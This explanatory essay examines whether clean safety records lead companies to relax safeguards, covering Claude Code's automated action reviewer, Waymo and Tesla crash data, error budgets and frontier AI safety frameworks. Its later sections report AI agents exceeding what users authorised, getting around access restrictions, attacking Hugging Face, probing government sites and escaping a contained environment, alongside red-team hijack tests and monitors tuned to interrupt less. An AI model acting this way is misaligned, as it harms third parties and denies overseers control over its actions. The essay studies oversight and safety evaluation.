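When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it presented the feature mainly as a safer choice for people who skipped prompts altogether. A separate language model reviews an action before it runs. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

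Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than an employee wanted. It missed 17 percent of them, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

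Anthropic could have built a stricter check. The quick first stage missed only 6.6 percent of dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks the actions the first stage flagged. This cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent, because the second stage lets through some dangerous actions that the first caught. Choosing between these results means deciding how much extra risk to accept in return for fewer interruptions.

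In March, Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Auto mode remained optional for large business customers and on cloud platforms, but Anthropic planned to make it the default there within about a month.

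On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The evidence it had published in August covered only Claude Code. Results from coding may be a poor guide to some of the other apps, because programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, but users can't take back a wrong email that an agent has sent.

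Other companies have also automated the review. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its check blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats that use the check are interrupted at least once. Competition may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, although the two companies may also have reached the same solution independently.

### Whether a safety margin shrank

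Approval prompts had already failed as a safeguard for people who approved every one without reading it when Anthropic replaced them with a check. In the experiment, testers let through 86 percent of the dangerous commands, and the check let through 11 percent. If those rates held in real use, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the check before more of them got through than under human approval.

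A careful user could still be worse off. Suppose a tenth of users refuse 95 percent of dangerous commands and the rest refuse fewer than 5 percent. The average would be close to the testers' 13.6 percent. For the careful tenth, a check that blocks 89 percent would more than double the share of dangerous commands that get through, from 5 to 11 percent. If these are the people who work on live databases, their losses could matter out of proportion to their share of users.

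Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and some do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action when he works on production infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, another engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Both examples come from Anthropic's publicity, so they may not be typical.

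Users who had switched the prompts off had the most to gain from the new default, but anyone who had already chosen a different default kept it. Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to change.

Removing approvals may also weaken the active monitoring that Anthropic had described in February. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions in parallel, checking in as needed, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. A manager at the health company Garner says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. People can't interrupt an agent while they are asleep, and following several sessions divides their attention, which made Parasuraman's participants miss failures. The experiment with planted prompts did not measure any loss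 of monitoring, because it compared only what happened at the moment of approval.

Harmless prompts may have led to the change, although a record of few incidents did not directly justify it. Almost every prompt was safe, so users had little reason to keep reading them. Once users stopped reading, the prompts gave little protection, and Anthropic had a good argument for removing them. The users and Anthropic both responded sensibly, but people now supervise fewer individual actions than before.

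Anthropic compared the check with the review that people actually gave. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the old prompts, but it doesn't show whether people would do better with far fewer prompts. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the check makes errors at the rates Anthropic reported in March. Out of a million actions, it would flag about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. Roughly 2 percent of the flagged actions would be dangerous, 200 times the share among all actions, so a person who saw only flagged actions would have much more reason to read them. Anthropic already does something like this with its own agents. According to Mint, automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious.

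### How far the evidence reaches

The data from real use are harder to interpret than the experiment. Among the flagged sessions, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3 percent under manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. These sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and a gap between the two modes remained at every level of severity.

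That comparison could be misleading if the safety systems flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose they flag 1 percent of manually approved sessions and 3 percent of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the result. There is no particular reason to think the rates differ this way, but Anthropic did not publish them.

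At Anthropic's request, outside firms also tested the check. Apollo Research ran simulated attacks, and the check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude agents with instructions hidden in websites and other material, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4 percent. But the firm repeated each of 72 scenarios ten times, so the bound could be as high as 4 percent. Even without the check, these attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

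A later trial raises doubts about human judgment even on decisions that people do consider. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 27, 2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50 percent.

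Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since judgment calls often have more than one reasonable answer. The trial also provides little evidence about whether people defer more as they gain experience. But it makes the finding that users reject 39 percent of plans less encouraging. Users are clearly reading some of the plans, but an agent can still influence which alternatives seem reasonable to them.

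## Crash records and expansion in driverless cars

Driverless taxis have a more complete public record than coding agents. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how many miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. US rules require it to report crashes, and police records provide a crash rate for human drivers in the same cities. Outsiders can therefore check whether Waymo took more risk as its record grew, and what happened afterwards.

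### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, by its driverless miles. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and miles traveled by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure because a federal study estimated that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

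By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, with these results:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's.

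The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than the human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. Waymo's own researchers did that study, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, has since independently reached a similar conclusion. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough that the police would probably have recorded them. The institute could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies. Waymo is the only major operator that discloses its driverless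 mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, but their age explains very little of Waymo's lower rate of injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

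None of this yet shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its reports because it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. Its figures imply about three crashes in the combined category, where human drivers would have had 58. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over the same distance with human drivers, so even a record of no deaths would only just count as good evidence.

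### New roads and a bolder style

California's regulators were wary of Waymo at first. In February 2024 the state's Public Utilities Commission suspended Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and Sunnyvale for up to 120 days, a week after the company's first recall (The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024)). By June 2025 the cars had driven 96 million miles, and Understanding AI reported 34 crashes that set off an airbag, compared with the 159 Waymo would have expected from human drivers.

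Waymo then expanded quickly. In November 2025 it began offering freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved driverless operation in the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo opened to people on a waiting list in Dallas and Houston in February 2026, and to everyone there in August. In July 2026 it was also preparing to run cars without a driver in four more cities.

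The cars also began to drive differently. In September 2025 a San Francisco driver watched two of them change lanes together in a tunnel, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco". A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a person would.

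### Cause or justification?

Ludwick did not mention the crash record as a reason for the change, and the timing supports his account. A study published in 2024 found that Waymo already had an 80 percent lower injury rate than human drivers after its first 7.1 million miles. If a good record had been enough to make the company bolder, the change could have come much earlier. Growth in San Francisco explains the timing better, since hesitant cars disrupt traffic more as their number grows.

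Waymo's crash record may not have been its reason for teaching its cars to cross double yellow lines, but it probably still made that decision possible. A company whose cars crashed more often than human drivers would be unlikely to teach them to do this, and a regulator would be unlikely to tolerate it.

It is also unclear whether bolder driving reduced the safety margin. Nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data are front-to-rear collisions, the type where its advantage over human drivers is smallest, at 48 percent. If some happen because a robotaxi hesitates and the driver behind does not, a more decisive car could be safer. But a car that waits less for pedestrians could be more dangerous. Waymo has not published a comparison of the two driving styles.

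The crash record plays a more explicit part in geographic expansion. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked the Public Utilities Commission to approve a revised passenger safety plan for its larger territory, and cited its lower crash rates in support. Waymo says that it decides whether software is safe enough through a separate review before release, and that good results on the road then build confidence that the same review will work in new areas. This is a fairly careful form of the feedback loop, because the crash record supports the review and doesn't replace it.

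Others see the crash record as a more direct reason to deploy. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical (eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025)). The analogy is strong for city streets like those in the data but weaker for freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out. Waymo could not use that benchmark to justify its freeway launch and relied instead on more than a year of freeway tests with employees and their guests, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*.

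Shortly before the freeway launch, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports her remark alongside state senator Dave Cortese's view that the company was "risking the ultimate tragedy" in its hurry to grow.

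### Crash rates after the change

Waymo's published rates are averages over its whole history, so a recent change hardly affects them. Subtracting the totals in one edition from those in the next shows recent changes more clearly. The table does this for airbag crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, using the June 2025 figures and Waymo's editions with data to December 2025 and June 2026.

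| Period | Million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2025 | 96 | 34 | 0.35 |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | about 14 | 0.19 |
| January to June 2026 | 92 | about 30 | 0.33 |

People had noticed the new style by September 2025, so the middle period probably includes both the old style and the new one. The rate rose in the first half of 2026, but only to about its earlier level. With so few crashes, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the last two periods about one time in ten.

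The rate of injury crashes fell, however, from 0.71 per million miles up to December 2025 to about 0.59 in the six months after that. In San Francisco, where most reports of assertive driving came from, it fell from 0.77 to about 0.48. Reckless lane changes and turns should produce more sideswipes and intersection crashes, but injury crashes of those two kinds rose only 35 percent, from 20 to 27, while total mileage grew by 59 percent.

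So there is no good evidence that the cars became more dangerous, though the injury figures for the four cities are compatible with anything from a 40 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. Waymo was also updating its software throughout, and other improvements may have hidden some harm from bolder driving, just as better brakes may have hidden carelessness in Robertson's study of regulated cars. The subtraction also assumes that Waymo counted crashes the same way each time, but the company has previously changed how it identifies injuries.

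Records of minor crashes can't show how driverless cars compare with human drivers, because since June 2025 companies no longer have to report many crashes that injure nobody and cause less than $1,000 of damage. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it therefore stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with a rate for human drivers.

Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet expanded, even though the crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

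### School buses and closed lanes

Most of Waymo's trouble in 2026 involved failures that do not appear in its crash statistics. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. From autumn 2025, school officials in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing these stopped buses, including one while a student was still crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, Waymo updated its software in November, and in December it recalled about 3,000 cars for a fix it had already installed. Austin counted at least five violations after the update (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, and Waymo refused, according to SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?*.

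In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the known violations came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped and then drove on. Nobody has published evidence that connects this behavior to the assertive style, although it resembles what an impatient driver would do.

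In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into standing water in San Antonio, Texas, and the flood swept it into a creek. The software made cars slow down for water on faster roads but did not necessarily make them stop. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo may have overcorrected, because earlier versions sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. If so, engineers fixed a frequent nuisance but exposed the cars to danger in rare floods. Waymo tightened its weather limits on the day of the incident, and it also suspended service in San Antonio and recalled 3,791 cars.

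Waymo relaxed its limits on freeway driving, tightened them and relaxed them again within a year. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones. A June recall listed at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026)). Freeway rides resumed in July. On November 5 three cars entered another closed construction zone, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets,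 and on November 19 it filed two more recalls.

The DMV had good reason to act even though, as Waymo has pointed out, nobody was hurt in these construction zones. After Waymo diagnosed the fault and changed its software, the cars did the same thing again near people working on foot. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence of how safely the cars drive around those workers.

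The DMV's ban and Waymo's pauses show that a bad record can lead regulators and companies to restore a safety margin, at least when the failures are visible and have an obvious cause. But the added caution has been narrow. The pauses applied to freeways or to places where cars had entered flooded streets, including parts of Georgia and Texas in May. In August, between the two freeway pauses, Waymo opened Dallas and Houston to the public and extended its California service to more of the newly approved area. No report suggests that Waymo made its cars less assertive in general.

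California had acted more severely in 2023 against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. That summer Cruise advertised that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. In August the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. About a week later, the DMV made the company halve its fleet after a crash with a fire engine. In October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

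### Tesla's promise about texting

Waymo's cars have no driver who could become inattentive, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car was "a little strict" about keeping eyes on the road. He said the company would look closely at the safety statistics in the next month or two, "but we will allow you to text and drive essentially". When someone asked a month later whether the latest version allowed texting, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) points out that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state and that Tesla's own manual warned against using a phone with its simpler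 Autopilot system.

Here too, the crash record looks more like a justification for the decision than a cause of it. Musk announced the decision before the review of the statistics, and he named no crash rate that would have changed his mind. He gave a commercial reason, that texting is "really what people want to do". His pay package also depends partly on reaching 10 million FSD subscriptions.

Even perfect crash statistics would be a poor justification for letting drivers text while using FSD, because they come from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. Suppose FSD makes a mistake that would cause a crash once in 10,000 miles, and attentive drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 such mistakes. The cars then crash once in 10 million miles. If drivers who are texting catch only 990, the cars crash once in a million miles, ten times as often with the same software. Alexandra Mueller,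 a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments no longer apply once the driver's role changes.

In late 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one, reasoning that the second mostly took notes, which others could do later. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the operator had been looking at her phone, and it criticized Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber does not seem to have made the change because of a good safety record, and a second operator might not have prevented the death. But when Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it again put two people in each car.

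### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla's executives have claimed that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Musk has shown a chart with 85 percent fewer crashes. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), draws largely on a Reuters investigation and makes four main objections:

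- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
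- It relied on data that cars send automatically, which may never arrive if a severe crash destroys the transmitter.

All four choices make FSD look safer, but probably by different amounts. The Swiss Re study suggests that drivers of the newest cars make only about 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than drivers overall, so the age of the cars alone could not produce a tenfold advantage. Comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes could distort the result much more, and it is the hardest choice to defend because federal data on human airbag crashes were available. The five-second window matters most when FSD creates a danger and the driver takes over too late.

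The senators' letter makes a stronger case that nobody outside Tesla can find out whether FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver; it does not show that FSD is. NHTSA does not require companies to report miles driven, and the senators say Tesla regularly redacts the details of its FSD crashes as confidential business information. They asked the agency to collect mileage, road type, the data behind public claims about safety, and reports of incidents other than crashes, such as illegal passes of school buses.

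Tesla had begun to relax its demands on drivers well before Musk's remarks about texting. At the end of 2022, it was planning to let experienced FSD users turn off the steering-wheel reminder. Those drivers had the most uneventful miles, so perhaps they least expected to need the wheel. By December 2025, according to Rogelberg, FSD did not require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

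## How frontier AI developers respond to quiet periods and to incidents

California's regulator could take Waymo's cars off the freeway, but frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly decide for themselves when to slow down. They have written safety frameworks to guide those decisions. An older rule from software engineering is a useful comparison because it ties the pace of change directly to the measured failure rate.

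### Google's error budget

Google sets a limit on how often an online service may fail and lets programmers keep releasing new code while failures stay within that limit. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) illustrates the rule with an invented game service that aims for 99.9 percent of requests to succeed. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

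Changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, according to Thurgood, so halting releases removes their most common cause. Google Cloud (2018) describes such a freeze as a last resort.

A team that has used only 200 of its 1,000 allowed failures can release more often or try something riskier. Google doesn't aim to leave the other 800 unused. Its *Embracing Risk* explains that extreme reliability slows the development of new features, and that users typically don't notice it because their phone or network fails more often than the service does.

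An error budget creates this feedback loop deliberately, and it works well when failures are frequent and mild. If 1,000 failures are expected, chance typically moves the count by about 30, so a total of 1,200 is a clear warning. But if a company tolerates one serious incident per million sessions and runs a million sessions a month, it would record no serious incidents in about 14 percent of months even at twice the tolerated rate. Under an error budget, it could then speed up releases.

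The budget also grows with use. A service that handles ten million requests can fail 10,000 times and stay within its budget, which is acceptable if photos don't load but not if medical records leak.

The failure count can also recover without anyone fixing the problem. Suppose one bad release causes 1,500 failures in a day, and the service otherwise fails 10 times a day. The total stays above 1,000 until the bad day drops out of the four-week window, and releases can then resume. Thurgood's policy therefore also requires the team to investigate any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget and to commit to at least one top-priority repair.

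### Rules based on what a model can do

Frontier developers' frameworks start from a model's capabilities rather than its failure rate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several kinds of danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines "critical capability levels" and calls for a safety review before the public release of a model that reaches one.

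Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to rely mainly on such thresholds. Its third version, from February 2026, gives more weight to regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

Under a capability threshold, a quiet year is no reason to relax safeguards. A model that could help cause a catastrophe needs them even if no model has yet caused one. This is sensible because a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its model Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI's framework would have required the delay even if no incident had occurred.

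But the same framework was less help with the attack itself, because its requirements at the High level apply mainly to release. The pre-release model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to an update by OpenAI (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the need for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

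### Where incidents enter the frameworks

Incident records inform deployment decisions partly through reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. Anthropic can also take incidents into account in its Risk Reports, though the reports do not tie a particular number of incidents to a particular restriction.

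Incidents also help developers judge whether safeguards are good enough. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of tests. By the rule of three, 100 clean tests would still allow a rate of up to 3 percent, and 30 would allow up to 10 percent. The result is still much more informative than a month of ordinary use without incidents, because every test gave the model an opportunity to attack.

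A record of few incidents is most likely to reduce a developer's safety margin when the developer decides who can use a model. OpenAI moves a model from closed research environments to use by employees and then to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage. Reviewers presumably consider what went wrong at the previous stage, and if very little did, that supports wider access. That may be good evidence, but employees and the public use models for different things, and the public includes people trying to misuse them.

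### ChatGPT's relaxed restrictions

In 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious after reports that it had reinforced users' delusions or discussed suicide with them in harmful ways. On October 14, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a chatbot with more personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults starting in December.

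Altman's post contained no figures, but OpenAI published figures 13 days later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm 65 percent less often in real use. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, 91 percent of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77 percent for the previous version.

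That is a substantial improvement, but ChatGPT has so many users that it could still give many bad answers. If it had 800 million weekly users, the 0.15 percent who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent came to about 1.2 million people. If each had one such conversation a week, and ChatGPT answered badly a tenth as often as in the difficult test, it would still give about 11,000 bad answers a week.

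OpenAI's figures also measured the model's answers rather than harm to users. Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at OpenAI, objected in the New York Times that the company had published how many users showed signs of distress without giving rates from earlier months for comparison. Nobody outside the company could check whether fewer people were being harmed.

The improvement was also measured before most of the relaxation took place, a problem similar to the one with Tesla's crash statistics. A warmer chatbot might lead people to confide in it more or rely on it for longer. OpenAI had tested for emotional reliance, so this was less of a leap than Musk's promise about texting, but tests of the cautious product can't establish how people will use it once it is relaxed.

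OpenAI only partly relaxed its restrictions. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default. It postponed the planned erotica from December into 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

Whether it did any harm is unclear. Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI that November mostly concerned an older model, so they don't show what happened afterwards. The 2025 estimates by Mengesha and colleagues cover the whole year, so they don't separate the later period from the earlier one.

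Altman said the restrictions were being relaxed because the product had improved, and that they had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people. This is the closest public case of a frontier developer relaxing restrictions because a harm seemed to be under control. It is an imperfect example of a good record causing the change, because Altman did not argue that a quiet period had shown the restrictions to be unnecessary.

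### Rules that changed because of rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a different reason for loosening requirements. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

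Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weaker makes some sense when the danger is misuse. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 100 would-be attackers, and 80 of them can get the same help from a rival. The safeguards then stop only 20, while inconveniencing honest users as much as before. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. The argument also fails for damage that a developer's own agents cause during training, because a rival's poor security doesn't make an attack by OpenAI's agents less harmful.

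Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave frontier development to less careful ones. However, critics can object that a company rarely has a significant lead in a close race, so the promise now lapses when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

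Neither company cited a low incident rate. Anthropic made its change before the summer's break-ins became public, and a worse record might have made the change harder to defend. The quiet period may therefore have allowed the loosening without causing it, much like Waymo's crash record when its cars became more assertive. When Anthropic later made automated checks the default in Claude Code, it also relied on comparative tests.

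### A long-running model, paused and restored

In spring 2026, OpenAI employees began limited use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around its access restrictions, behavior that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.

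Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then gave employees limited access again, with the monitor running.

What happened next comes closer than the ChatGPT case to the loop that safety researchers fear. After several weeks, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version conservative and had since been adjusting it to interrupt less. OpenAI says the adjustments did not weaken protection. That may be true, since a monitor can learn to ignore harmless behavior, but fewer interruptions can also mean more missed incidents. To show which happened, OpenAI would have to publish how many bad actions each version of the monitor caught on the same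 sessions.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it found that a group of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face the week before. The reassuring weeks involved one closely monitored model, so they were not evidence about agents elsewhere in the company. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had not covered every training or test run in which models used tools.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

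After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also restricted access to the prototype involved. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then examined each kind of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release.

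Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts estimated the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experiments were still on hold at the start of September.

OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that models write, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it covers. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to stop the activity, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue.

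In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led it to respond sooner. The company evidently found it easier to act on a publicly known attack than on the earlier warnings.

Astra's delay overlapped with these pauses but had a different cause. OpenAI finished its assessment, concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and began releasing it on September 3, just under four weeks after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI initially limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

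Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging while both prepared for expected stock-market listings.

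In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it still paused particular activities after incidents. On August 31, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber tests by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

### September and the model OpenAI held back

On September 20, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, but accounts of the trigger differ. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) ties the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government sites.

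OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI also barred the models in training from the internet, and this was still company policy in mid-November.

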